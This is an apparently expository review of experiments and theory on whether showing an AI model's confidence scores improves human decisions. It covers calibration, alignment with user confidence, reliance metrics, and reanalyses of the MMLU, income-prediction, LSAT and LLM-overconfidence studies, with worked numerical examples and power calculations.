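| Medium | 20% | 80% | |
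| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The scores are calibrated, since the cells in each column average to that column's score of 40%, 50% or 80%. The user's own confidence is also informative, because the answer is yes 20% of the time when it is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high. A user who relies on only the score, or only their own confidence, can be right 60% of the time. A user who said yes in the three cells marked 80% and no in the others would be right 80% of the time. But at a score of 50%, they would have to say yes when their confidence was medium and no when it was high. Without such reversals, a user can be right at most 70% of the time.

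The scores are calibrated only on average across users' confidence levels. At a score of 50%, the answer is yes 80% of the time for a moderately confident user and 20% of the time for a highly confident one. Even a score that makes perfect use of all the information available to the model can have this flaw, because the user may have information the model lacks. The table is contrived, but the proof needs only one such reversal.

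Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned with the user's confidence if the true frequency of yes never falls as both confidences rise. With perfect alignment, some sensible rule is also the best possible one. If the frequency falls by at most α, such a rule loses at most 2.5α in accuracy. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the table, the interface would then show 20% or 80% in each cell, and the user could follow the score. But the interface needs the user's confidence before it shows a score, as in a two-stage design.

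They looked for the effect in existing data from 471 people who had judged the period of paintings, sarcasm in online comments, photographs of cities, and whether people's incomes exceeded $50,000. In all four tasks, participants separated yes cases from no cases better with the model's help than alone, but they beat the model only on the city photographs, where alignment was almost perfect. However, the tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise treating the result with caution.

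*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment in which participants guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise their answer. Of the 703 recruits, about 100 were assigned to each of four groups, and the rest supplied data for recalibrating the scores.

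Three groups saw the same calibrated probabilities, but the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards each group could see. In the low-alignment group, they biased the visible cards towards the AI's probability, so among piles with the same AI probability, those with more red cards tended to look less red. They biased the cards the opposite way in a second group and left them unbiased in the third.

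When a participant's first guess was not the better bet for that pile, the two groups with higher alignment ended up choosing the better colour more often, by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The theory doesn't explain a difference that large, because alignment limits the best accuracy a rational user can reach, and that limit barely differed between the groups. The groups had also seen differently biased cards, so they differed in evidence as well as alignment. The fourth group is a cleaner test because it saw cards biased in the same way as the low-alignment group, and only the AI's probabilities were changed, by multicalibration. It gained about two points over the low-alignment group, and the evidence for this gain was weak where the first guess had been poor and strong where it had been good.

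Alignment might also make a score easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that under perfect alignment the best rule is a cut-off on the score for each level of the user's confidence. Someone with four levels of confidence who sees 12 different scores then has four cut-offs to learn and not 48 separate decisions. Over *T* questions, the total loss from not yet knowing the best rule grows at most in proportion to

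$$\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T},$$

where |*H*| is the number of levels of user confidence. Without alignment, for any way of learning there are problems on which the loss grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T},$$

where |*B*| is the number of different scores. The learner in these results is an algorithm that finds out the right answer every time. On data from two earlier human experiments, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could still learn with less loss when alignment was imperfect, but whether people learn faster too remains to be tested.

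### Following too often, or on the wrong questions

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes two kinds of loss. One comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and the other from following it on the wrong questions. To separate them, the paper uses an intermediate figure, the accuracy of an ideal user who must follow the model exactly as often as the participant did but can choose on which questions to do so. This rate counts only questions on which the participant and the model disagree.

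Suppose there are 100 such disagreements, with these invented figures:

| Model's score | Disagreements | Model right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 70% | 20% |
| Low | 50 | 30% | 50% |

The best fixed rule is to always follow the model, which gives 50 right answers, compared with 35 for never following it. The ideal user follows the model only on the 50 questions with high scores and gets 60 right. A participant who follows it on 60% of the questions regardless of score would get 44 right on average. An ideal user who also had to follow the model 60 times would choose all the high-score questions and ten low-score ones, and would get 58 right.

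Of the 16 answers the participant loses, two are therefore due to following the model too often (the reliance loss) and 14 to following it on the wrong questions (the discrimination loss). The framework divides both losses by the ten-answer difference between the ideal user and the best fixed rule, to make results from different tasks comparable. The example also shows why telling people to rely less on the model can be unhelpful. If this participant followed the model on 50% of the questions, the ideal rate, but still ignored the score, their expected total would drop from 44 to 42.5.

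In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations failed to help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because they made people rely on the AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* confirms that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but finds that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Confidence scores are meant to address that problem, so tasks like this one look like a good place to test them.

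A second reanalysis concerns an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal user would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed it. The participants were in the same position as the user who is right 40% of the time. Such an experiment can't show much about whether people can combine their own judgement with a model's.

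These estimates depend on what the ideal user is assumed to have been able to know. When almost every question is unique, the data contain no repeated cases for estimating the chance that the AI is right. In its main analysis, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats the outcomes as if they had been predictable, which makes the ideal user look better than any real user could be. A more conservative analysis that groups similar questions led to the same conclusions.

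### What the calculations take for granted

Li and Steyvers describe their ideal user as well calibrated, fully informed about what the AI's scores mean and able to combine this information rationally. But Ma and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people misjudge their own accuracy, including a study that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. An overconfident user may reject a right answer with a score of 80% because they feel 90% sure of a wrong one, and improving the model's score wouldn't correct that overconfidence. Participants in the dot experiment also had 100 rounds of feedback to learn what the scores meant, whereas chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right.

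The formula and the decision-theoretic framework also simplify the user's choices. They let the user pick only their own answer or the model's, although on a four-option question a low score might lead someone to a third answer. The alignment results apply only to yes-or-no questions, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez leave questions with more options for later work.

All these models also treat the user's own answer as fixed before the score appears. A low score might make someone reread the question and find the right answer, and a high one might stop them from thinking about it. The ideal-user calculation gives an upper limit only if the score doesn't change how people think about the question. If a low score makes them think harder, they could gain even where the calculation predicts no benefit.

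## The 2024 experiment with MMLU questions and nine groups of users

Kapoor and colleagues trained models to estimate whether an answer is correct, and ended their 2024 paper with a test on people. In the test, 181 participants answered MMLU questions, most of them with help from a language model, and the researchers varied the score shown beside the model's answer. They say that many earlier papers on language models' confidence had given human-AI collaboration as a motive, but that none had tested its scores on users. They call their study preliminary, and found a link between the scores and how often people agreed with the model, but little difference in how many questions people got right.

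### The questions and the interface

The questions and software came from Bhatt and colleagues' work on learning when to show a person help. Their interface, Modiste, presents one question at a time, names its subject and, if the participant is meant to get help, shows the model's answer. The submit button stays locked for ten seconds to encourage people to try the question. Participants get feedback after each question and see a running score.

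The 180 questions formed three fixed sets of 60, balanced across four subjects, and each participant got one set. Bhatt and colleagues used only questions of up to 150 characters, which left 264 in elementary mathematics, 197 in high school biology, 98 in US foreign policy and 47 in high school computer science, 45 of which they used. In pilot studies, they looked for subjects in which a fair number of people did well but few did well in all four. They also favoured foreign policy questions that pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants therefore probably knew more about these questions than untrained workers know about MMLU as a whole. This suits a test of confidence scores, because a score is of little use to people who know nothing about the question.

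Kapoor and colleagues recruited participants through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, accepting only people in the United States whose first language was English. They told participants that the study would take about 30 minutes and paid a base rate of $9 an hour. They also promised a bonus of up to $10 for correct answers, but ultimately paid it to everyone. The promised bonus gave participants a reason to maximise accuracy, even where they would have scored better on reliance sensibility by rejecting a doubtful answer and guessing another.

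### From GPT-3.5 to Mistral

Kapoor and colleagues refer to text-davinci-003, the model in the original study, as GPT-3.5. With its accuracy of 29% in mathematics, 89% in biology, 87% in foreign policy and 91% in computer science, someone who copied every answer would have scored

$$\frac{29 + 89 + 87 + 91}{4} = 74\%.$$

Kapoor and colleagues first added confidence scores to these answers and noticed that participants overwhelmingly accepted the model's answers. They call this rational, given how often the model was right. Some participants in the earlier study by Bhatt and colleagues had described the same habit. One said they had felt confident in anything the AI highlighted, and another said they had sometimes trusted it too much and not thought the answer through.

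A confidence score could add little to these answers. In three subjects the model was right about nine times in ten, so only someone almost certain of a different answer should have overruled it. In mathematics it did barely better than a blind guess, so participants who could solve a question themselves should have done so. The subject labels and the feedback let participants learn this difference quickly. If the mistakes fell at random within each subject, a participant had an 85% chance of seeing at least three in the first five mathematics questions, but only about a 1% chance of seeing that many in the first five biology questions. Someone who relied on the model outside mathematics, and got 80% of the mathematics questions right alone, would have got about 87% of all questions right. The subject label therefore acted as a rough confidence score with two levels, and participants in the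 answer-only condition also saw it.

Kapoor and colleagues wanted a less lopsided pattern of right and wrong answers, so they generated new ones with Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model trained to follow instructions. They always took the most probable next token, which gives one fixed answer per question. Participants in different groups could therefore see the same answers with different scores. The paper charts Mistral's accuracy in each subject but doesn't give the numbers. All the agreement results in the main text are for Mistral's answers, and the GPT-3.5 results appear only in an appendix.

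### Three kinds of score

The zero-shot score needs no extra training. It comes from a variant of Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false method, with "yes" and "no" as the possible replies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

The term "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples.

The fine-tuned score uses a similar query, but the model was trained to answer it. Kapoor and colleagues trained the added weights on graded answers using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged. A penalty kept the trained model's predictions close to the original model's. Averaged over six models, the penalty cut the expected calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, while the AUROC changed little, from 0.70 to 0.72. The researchers used another 2,000 graded answers to rescale the scores.

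The random score for each question was drawn from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. A participant with 60 questions would see about 15 scores below 25%, some of them beside answers that turned out to be right.

The zero-shot scores also covered a narrower range. In the published charts, they lie mostly between about 30% and 50%, while the fine-tuned scores lie mostly between about 40% and 70%. Kapoor and colleagues note that the zero-shot scores gave participants little information because most were clustered together.

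### Who was in the nine groups

Kapoor and colleagues report 20 participants per variant, plus one extra because of how the software allocated question sets, which makes nine variants. They do not list them in one place. They do mention a group without a model, a group that saw the model's answer alone, and groups with each kind of score, and they ran variants with both models. One arrangement that fits is this:

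| What participants saw | No model | Mistral's answers | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1 group | | |
| Answer, no score | | 1 group | 1 group |
| Answer and zero-shot score | | 1 group | 1 group |
| Answer and fine-tuned score | | 1 group | 1 group |
| Answer and random score | | 1 group | 1 group |

This account of the nine groups is a reconstruction, and others could also fit the paper. The main text describes all 181 people as working with Mistral, which cannot be quite right if some worked without a model. It also once calls the most influential score "LoRA + Probe", but the chart labels it "LoRA + Prompt", the name of the fine-tuned score described above. Some of the nine groups may have seen another kind of score on Mistral's answers.

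The published agreement charts cover only three of the nine groups, or about 60 people and 3,600 decisions. Each group was split across three question sets, so only about seven people in a group answered any particular question.

People in the answer-only condition did not see the page of instructions about model confidence that the score groups saw. Any difference between the answer-only group and the score groups could therefore come partly from being told to think about confidence. The random-score group controls for this.

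### Agreement, accuracy and the weakest participants

For each kind of score, Kapoor and colleagues drew two curves, one for the scores of answers that participants agreed with and one for the scores of answers they rejected. If agreement has nothing to do with the score, the curves have the same shape. The curves differed for fine-tuned scores because participants agreed more often with high-scoring answers than with low-scoring ones. With random scores, agreement generally did not depend on the score. The zero-shot scores varied too little to separate accepted answers clearly from rejected ones.

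Kapoor and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to confidence scores and use their relative size to decide whether to rely on the model. They repeat this on their conference slides without the paper's caveats. In the paper, they also say that calibrated confidence influences behaviour. But the fine-tuned scores differed from the zero-shot scores in level and spread as well as calibration, so comparing them cannot show that calibration was responsible.

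Average accuracy was about the same in the three groups shown in the agreement charts. The largest differences in the study were between people who had no model and people who had any kind of model assistance. Kapoor and colleagues also chart reliance sensibility for each group, but they do not report group averages or significance tests for either measure, including for the GPT-3.5 variants. Readers therefore cannot tell from the text how much the fine-tuned scores raised or lowered accuracy compared with the answer alone, or how certain the difference is.

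Kapoor and colleagues say that the scores helped the lowest-performing users most and had less effect on average accuracy. These claims are compatible. For example, if the five weakest people in a group of 20 each gained eight percentage points and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only two percentage points.

Each participant stayed in one group throughout and took no earlier test that would show who was weak to begin with. Evidence that the confidence scores helped weak participants must therefore come from comparing the lowest performers in different groups, and a few unusual people can change that comparison a great deal. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the lowest accuracy among 20 people varies by about five points from one sample to the next by chance.

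Weak participants could also improve without learning anything from the score. Someone who knows little but often overrules the model would gain by following it more often, regardless of the question. Even an uninformative number could have that effect if it made the model look authoritative. Kapoor and colleagues do not say whether the random scores also helped the weakest participants.

### What participants said about the scores

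Kapoor and colleagues print six comments from the end of the study, and five describe using the scores. One participant wrote, "if it had a confidence of less than 50% it made me very skeptical." Another agreed almost automatically when the score was above 45%, but below that tried to remember what they knew and reason through the question. A third was hesitant at first because the scores were low, but grew comfortable with anything above 40%. The participant who did not use the scores said they relied on the AI whenever they had no confidence in their own answer.

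That last policy gives the best accuracy if the user knows nothing and the score is above the 25% threshold. A strict 50% cut-off would lower the same user's accuracy, particularly with the zero-shot scores, since nearly all of them were below 50%. But low scores prompted the person with the 45% cut-off to think harder rather than simply reject the answer, a possible benefit that the ideal-user calculation leaves out. The same person agreed almost automatically with answers scored above 45%, which risks accepting wrong answers without enough thought.

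The comments are the most direct evidence in the paper that some people read the numbers. They can't show how many did, because they are only a selection and people don't always behave as they say. Kapoor and colleagues don't say which score each of these participants had seen.

### Agreement can follow a score that nobody reads

The agreement charts can't show on their own whether people read the scores, because some questions are easier than others for both people and models. On an easy question, the model tends to be right and to have a high score, and the participant tends to know the answer and therefore to agree. Agreement would then rise with the score even if nobody looked at it.

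An invented example shows how large this effect can be. In it, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, but nobody sees them. Within each half, the participant's mistakes are independent of the model's, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

| | Hard questions, hidden score 45% | Easy questions, hidden score 65% |
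|---|---|---|
| Model right | 45% | 65% |
| Participant right alone | 30% | 75% |
| Agreement if participants never see the model's answer | 26% | 52% |
| Agreement if they see it and adopt it in half of all disagreements | 63% | 76% |

In the third row, participants and the model happen to choose the same option, because both are right or both make the same mistake. In the last row, participants can see the model's answer but treat it the same way on every question. Agreement is still 13 percentage points higher on questions where the hidden score is higher.

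The random-score group does not rule this out. Random scores are unrelated to difficulty, so even if people ignored the scores altogether, agreement would rise with the fine-tuned scores and stay flat with the random ones, which is the pattern Kapoor and colleagues report. The clustered zero-shot scores are also consistent with this explanation, because scores that barely vary cannot follow difficulty closely.

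The flat line in the random group fits slightly poorly with the claim that people react to scores, because someone who took the numbers at face value would have agreed more at 90% than at 10%. Participants may have soon learned from the feedback that the scores were useless, or they may have paid little attention to them from the start. If the first explanation is right, agreement should follow the random scores on the first few questions but not later. The paper does not give results by question order.

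A better test is to take the answer-only group and plot its agreement against the fine-tuned scores that its members never saw. If agreement rises just as steeply there, difficulty explains the whole pattern. If it rises less steeply, the difference is evidence that people used the score. These invented agreement rates show the two possibilities:

| | Agreement at low fine-tuned scores | Agreement at high fine-tuned scores | Difference |
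|---|---|---|---|
| Group that sees the scores | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Answer-only group, if nobody uses the scores | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Answer-only group, if people do use them | 62% | 74% | 12 points |

In a statistical model, let *s*ⱼ be the fine-tuned score for question *j*, and let *V*ᵢ be 1 if participant *i* can see it and 0 otherwise. The chance that the participant agrees with the model could then follow

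$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{agree}_{ij}) = \alpha + \beta s_j + \gamma V_i + \delta s_j V_i.$$

β represents the link between score and agreement when the score is hidden, including the effect of difficulty, and γ represents any general change in agreement when people see scores. δ is the coefficient that would support the claim, because it measures how much more closely agreement follows the score when people can see it. A fuller analysis would also give each participant and each question its own baseline.

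Kapoor and colleagues do not report this comparison, although their design should allow it without new participants. The answers were fixed, so each has one fine-tuned score whether or not users saw it. Even without an answer-only group for Mistral, agreement in the zero-shot and random groups could be compared with the fine-tuned scores, since those groups saw the same model's answers. That comparison would be less clean because those groups saw other numbers.

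Shuffling the fine-tuned scores among the questions would have been another useful control. The scores would keep the same range and average but lose their information about each question. Participants would see believable numbers between about 40% and 70%, whereas random scores such as 3% or 98% are easy to recognise as odd once participants get feedback. If participants still agreed more often when the shuffled scores were higher, they must have been reading the scores, because shuffling breaks the link between score and difficulty.

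### How large a difference 20 people per group can show

With 20 people per group, the study could reliably detect only large differences in average accuracy. For two groups of *n* people whose individual accuracies have standard deviation σ, the smallest true difference that an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five (80% power) is about

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

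The paper does not state the standard deviation. If we assume it was ten percentage points, the formula gives 8.9 points as the smallest true difference that the study would detect four times out of five with groups of 20. Luck alone can produce a standard deviation of about six points when people answer 60 questions and get around 60% right, and differences in knowledge add to that. Even with a standard deviation of six points, a true difference would have to be more than five points for the study to detect it that often.

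If two groups had exactly the same average under the ten-point assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from about six points in favour of the score to six points against it. "Approximately the same average accuracy" is therefore compatible with either a useful benefit or real harm. Comparing more groups does not solve this, because nine groups form 36 pairs and some would probably appear to differ by chance.

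The formula from Li and Steyvers gives an idea of how large a benefit one should expect. Suppose that the model is right 55% of the time and its scores have an AUROC of 0.72, the average for the fine-tuned scores of six models. The 55% is an assumption too. For users who are equally likely to be right alone on every question, the results are as follows:

| User right alone | Best accuracy without scores | Ideal user's accuracy with scores | Gain |
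|---|---|---|---|
| 34.5% | 55% | 56.4% | 1.4 points |
| 45% | 55% | 58.8% | 3.8 points |
| 55% | 55% | 62.8% | 7.8 points |

Even the largest of these gains is smaller than the nine points that groups of 20 can reliably detect, and it assumes an ideal user who knows exactly how far to trust the model. Detecting a gain of four points with the same standard deviation and power would require about 100 people per group. Real participants who had been overruling the model unwisely could gain more than the amounts in the table, because they would start below 55%. Still, a study of this size could easily miss a benefit of the predicted size, so the similar averages are weak evidence that scores don't help.

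The agreement results for each group come from 1,200 decisions made by only 20 people. Someone who agrees with almost everything will do so across many questions, so these decisions carry less information than 1,200 decisions from different people would. Any confidence interval for the link between score and agreement would have to account for this.

### Three cautions from Kapoor and colleagues

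Kapoor and colleagues give three reasons not to treat the study as conclusive about whether showing confidence is useful. The first is that participants got feedback after every question, so they could quickly work out how reliable the model was even without a score. In ordinary use, people often do not find out whether an answer was right, so the score might be more useful there.

The example of GPT-3.5 and mathematics supports this, because the subject label and the feedback together gave people much of the information that a confidence score is meant to give. But feedback can also make a score more useful, by letting people learn whether the answers this model marks 45% are right more or less often than that. The participant who became comfortable with scores above 40% seems to have learned something like this. Someone who never saw the correct answers might have kept rejecting answers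 with such scores. The experiment may therefore have understated or overstated the benefit of scores, and a version without feedback would be needed to find out which.

Kapoor and colleagues also note that MMLU questions can be hard for non-experts. Participants did much better with a model than without one, which suggests that many needed the answer more than they needed advice on when to distrust it. An earlier experiment by Bhatt and colleagues, which used the same kind of questions, is consistent with this. People who saw the model's answer only when Modiste chose to show it did better than people without help, but on average no better than people who always saw it. Kapoor and colleagues expect behaviour to vary more in settings where people are more confident in their own abilities. According to the calculations above, scores could also raise accuracy more in those settings, as long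 as that confidence is justified.

Kapoor and colleagues also caution that people cannot always process numerical confidence reliably or judge their own uncertainty well, and suggest that another format might help more. The cut-offs participants mentioned in their comments illustrate the difficulty. A participant who distrusts everything below 50% would distrust nearly all the answers with zero-shot scores, but far fewer of the same answers with fine-tuned scores.

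## Experiments that compare showing a score with hiding it

Kapoor and colleagues did not report whether people also agree with the model more often at higher scores when the scores are hidden. An earlier experiment made that comparison with a simpler kind of AI. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict incomes with help from a classifier, and showed half of them its confidence scores.

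### Predicting incomes

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. For each case, they saw eight facts about a person from a 1994 census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw, beside each fact, how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned more than that amount. The classifier was trained on data from the same census and was right about 84% of the time on cases held back for testing.

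Participants first made their own prediction. They then saw the information about the AI assigned to their group and chose between their own prediction and the AI's. They practised on 20 cases before the 40 that counted, and learned the right answer after every case. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one.

People in the score groups read that the prediction was "correct N times out of 10" for similar individuals, where N out of 10 was the classifier's rounded probability. Zhang and colleagues chose this wording because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They had checked that the classifier's probabilities closely matched the outcomes.

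The experiment varied three things, which made eight groups of nine people: whether people saw the AI's confidence, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the AI was given the marital status of the person in each case. People who did not see the prediction still had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI.

For each participant, Zhang and colleagues drew eight cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, because a random selection would have contained few cases on which the AI was unsure. This sampling lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%, which is also the average of the bands' midpoints. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

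### Reliance followed the score, but accuracy did not improve

People who could not see the AI's confidence switched to its prediction at about the same rate in every confidence band. Compared with them, people who saw the score seemed to switch slightly less when it was below 60%, about as often when it was between 60% and 80%, and clearly more when it was above 80%. The effect of showing the score depended on its level (p < 0.001), and the pattern was much the same among people who had to delegate without seeing the AI's prediction. Showing the score also increased switching overall (p = 0.035).

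Agreement was higher in the high bands even for people who saw no score, as we would expect from the difficulty of the cases alone. But the difference in agreement between high and low bands was larger for people who saw the score (p = 0.005), which is good evidence that they used it.

The final accuracy of people who saw the score did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no score. Zhang and colleagues had expected people to outperform the AI at least when its confidence score was low, since a low score was a reason to rely on their own judgment, but people did not outperform it in those cases.

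A little algebra, which is not in the paper, shows why. Within one confidence band, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the participant's accuracy alone and *s* the share of disagreements in which the participant switches. With two options, exactly one side is right in every disagreement, and the cases in which only the AI is right exceed those in which only the person is right by *a* − *h*. If people can't tell these cases apart within the band, then

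$$\text{final accuracy} = h + s\,(a-h).$$

The same formula holds for blind delegation if *s* is the share of all cases handed over. Over the whole experiment, *a* − *h* was only ten percentage points. If the score had made people switch 20 percentage points more often in every band, their accuracy would have risen by just two points. Concentrating the extra switching in the high bands hardly changes this. Suppose that the gap between the AI and the participants was 15 points in the top two bands and that the score raised switching there by 30 points. Since those bands hold two fifths of the cases, the overall gain would be

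$$0.4 \times 0.3 \times 15 = 1.8 \text{ points}.$$

The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. With 36 people in each group and 40 cases per person, chance variation makes true differences below about four points hard to detect, by the same 80% standard as before. A large benefit was not possible in this experiment, but the accuracy result is compatible with a small one.

The scores had little room to improve accuracy because cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, though the gap was smaller in the lowest. An ideal user would therefore have followed the AI every time, with or without a score. Low scores led people to fall back on their own judgements, which were no better than the AI's. High scores encouraged people to accept the AI's predictions, but they would have disagreed with few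 of those anyway.

Suppose instead that the participants had been right 65% of the time in every band. They would then have done better than the AI in the lowest band, where it was right about 55% of the time. Someone who relied on their own judgement there and followed the AI elsewhere would have been right 77% of the time, only two percentage points more often than someone who always followed the AI, even though the score was well calibrated.

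In half the groups, Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, from the AI, and they told those participants about it. But the AI's test accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%, so marital status can't have added much once the other seven facts were known. Participants in these groups did not switch to the AI's predictions less often than participants whose AI had all eight facts.

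In a second experiment, nine more people did the same task with an explanation in place of a score. A bar chart showed how strongly each fact had pushed the AI towards predicting a higher or lower income. In principle, people could tell that the AI was unsure when the bars nearly cancelled out. The researchers suspect that this wasn't obvious to people without training in machine learning, who may have just checked whether the most important facts looked sensible.

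They compared this group, which saw the prediction with an explanation, with the two matching groups from the first experiment, which saw the prediction with or without a score. People switched more often with the score than with the prediction alone (p = 0.011) or with the explanation (p < 0.001), while the explanation made no measurable difference to switching (p = 0.66). Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, and was if anything lower with the explanation. This is weak evidence about explanations, because each group had nine people and one group was recruited separately. But it does suggest that the score's effect on switching did not come simply from seeing more information about the AI.

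### Law school questions

People have more to gain from a score when their mistakes differ from the AI's. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for such conditions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two of the tasks, people judged whether a beer review or a book review was positive or negative. In the third, described earlier with the decision-theoretic reanalysis, they answered 20 four-option LSAT questions from a preparation book.

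The AI for the LSAT questions was RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had trained further on logical reasoning questions. It got 65% of the 20 questions right, compared with 67% for people in a pilot study. About 100 people took part in each condition of the main experiment. They saw the AI's recommendation before answering, as in a one-stage design, but in a separate panel to discourage them from simply copying it. They earned 30 cents for each correct answer, plus bonuses for high overall accuracy.

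People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence did 20.1% better, in relative terms, than people without help. If unassisted accuracy was close to the pilot's 67%, that is a gain of about 13 percentage points, to about 80%. The paper reports accuracy directly for the beer reviews, where people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people with the AI and its confidence 89%. The relative gain on the book reviews was only 2.2%.

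These results are better than those of Zhang and colleagues, and the pattern of errors fits the same explanation. On the LSAT questions and the beer reviews, the AI was right on a fair number of items that most people got wrong, and people could correct some of the AI's mistakes on items they found easy. On the book reviews, the AI's answers added less to people's own judgment. But the results don't show that the confidence score was the cause, because no group saw the AI's answer without it.

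Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations add anything to a simple form of assistance, and they considered an answer with a confidence score a stronger baseline than an answer alone. They cite evidence that models' confidence generally tracks their errors and that information about uncertainty can improve people's decisions. Assuming that confidence scores help is reasonable in a study of explanations, but a study of the scores themselves would have to test it.

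The model's answers alone could account for the whole LSAT gain. Suppose a person knows the answers to 56% of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options, they would score

$$56\% + 44\% \times 25\% = 67\%.$$

If they kept the answers they knew and copied the AI on the rest, and it was right 65% of the time on those too, they would score

$$56\% + 44\% \times 65\% \approx 85\%.$$

This is more than the 80% estimated above, without anyone looking at a score. Real people are less certain of what they know, and the AI may do worse on the questions they find hard. Still, the calculation shows how much a person can gain just by asking for help when stuck. In the post-experiment survey, 13% of the answers the researchers analysed described doing this.

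The score on the LSAT screen was also an unusual one. In the published screenshot, the confidence is rescaled so that the figures for the two most likely options add up to 100%. If the model gave the four options 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%, the first would appear with a confidence of

$$\frac{45}{45+25} \approx 64\%.$$

Such a score overstates the chance that the answer is right and can never fall below 50%. Someone who distrusted only answers scored below 50%, as some participants in the Kapoor study did, would never have had reason to overrule this AI.

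Some people did report using the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues sorted 409 written answers about how people had worked with the AI across the three tasks. Of these, 90 (22%) mentioned the AI's confidence, and 24 described a cut-off, mostly between 80% and 100%. The share who mentioned confidence was about the same with and without explanations. These figures probably miss people who used the score without mentioning it.

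### What explanations added to the score

For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote arguments of one or two sentences, based on the preparation book where possible. One group saw an argument for the AI's top answer, and another saw arguments for its top two answers. A third group always saw the first argument but saw the second only when the AI's confidence was low. None of these groups was significantly more accurate than people who saw just the answer and its score.

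On the LSAT questions and the beer reviews, people followed the AI more often when they saw an argument for its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the averages. Even so, more people on the LSAT task found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations. The share was 63% for arguments that adapted to the AI's confidence and 66% for arguments on both sides, compared with 45% for a score alone.

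The adaptive explanations came closer to doing what a confidence score is supposed to do. When the AI was unsure, they showed people the case for its second choice, and people agreed with the AI less often. But people's accuracy did not improve significantly. Bansal and colleagues point out that someone who rejects a doubtful answer still has to find the right one. People also have to spot the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, and a warning that appears only at low confidence can't help with those.

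### A larger trial with language models

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a more recent trial that randomly assigned people to see a language model's answer alone, the answer with the model's stated confidence, or neither. The LSAT experiment had no answer-only condition.

 

Each person got ten yes-or-no reasoning problems, with answers from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. People answered alone first and could then revise. The main analysis covers 1,161 of the 1,364 people who finished. The researchers excluded the rest based on how confident those people said they were in their own answers. A model's score can affect that confidence, so the exclusions may have made the groups somewhat less comparable.

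| | Answer only | Answer and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People (at ten questions each) | 386 | 379 |
| Accuracy before seeing the model's answer | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| People's confidence in their own answer before | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| People's confidence afterwards | 77.7% | 84.5% |

Final accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher when people saw the score. Treating all the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to 3.0 points, and allowing for differences between people would probably widen it. The result is therefore consistent with a small benefit or a slight harm, but a gain of five or ten points is unlikely for scores and questions of this kind.

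The score had a much clearer effect on how sure people felt. Their confidence rose by 16 points when they saw the score with the answer and by 11 points when they saw only the answer. By the end, the answer-only group overestimated their accuracy by about nine points on average, and the group that also saw the score overestimated theirs by almost 15. The final difference in confidence between the groups was nearly seven points, which is far too large to be due to chance in groups of this size.

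Comparing accuracy alone would miss this harm. Someone who is wrongly sure of an answer has less reason to look it up or ask a colleague. The scores in this trial were the models' own stated confidence, which the paper finds was too high, so better calibrated scores might have had a different effect.

People in the score group also spent less time on their own first answers than the other groups did, and this difference developed over successive rounds. They may have begun to count on getting help afterwards. Their first answers were only 0.6 points less accurate than those of the answer-only group, so there is little sign that spending less time did much harm within ten questions. But the difference in time is a reason to doubt the assumption in the ideal-user calculations that a score leaves people's own answers unchanged.

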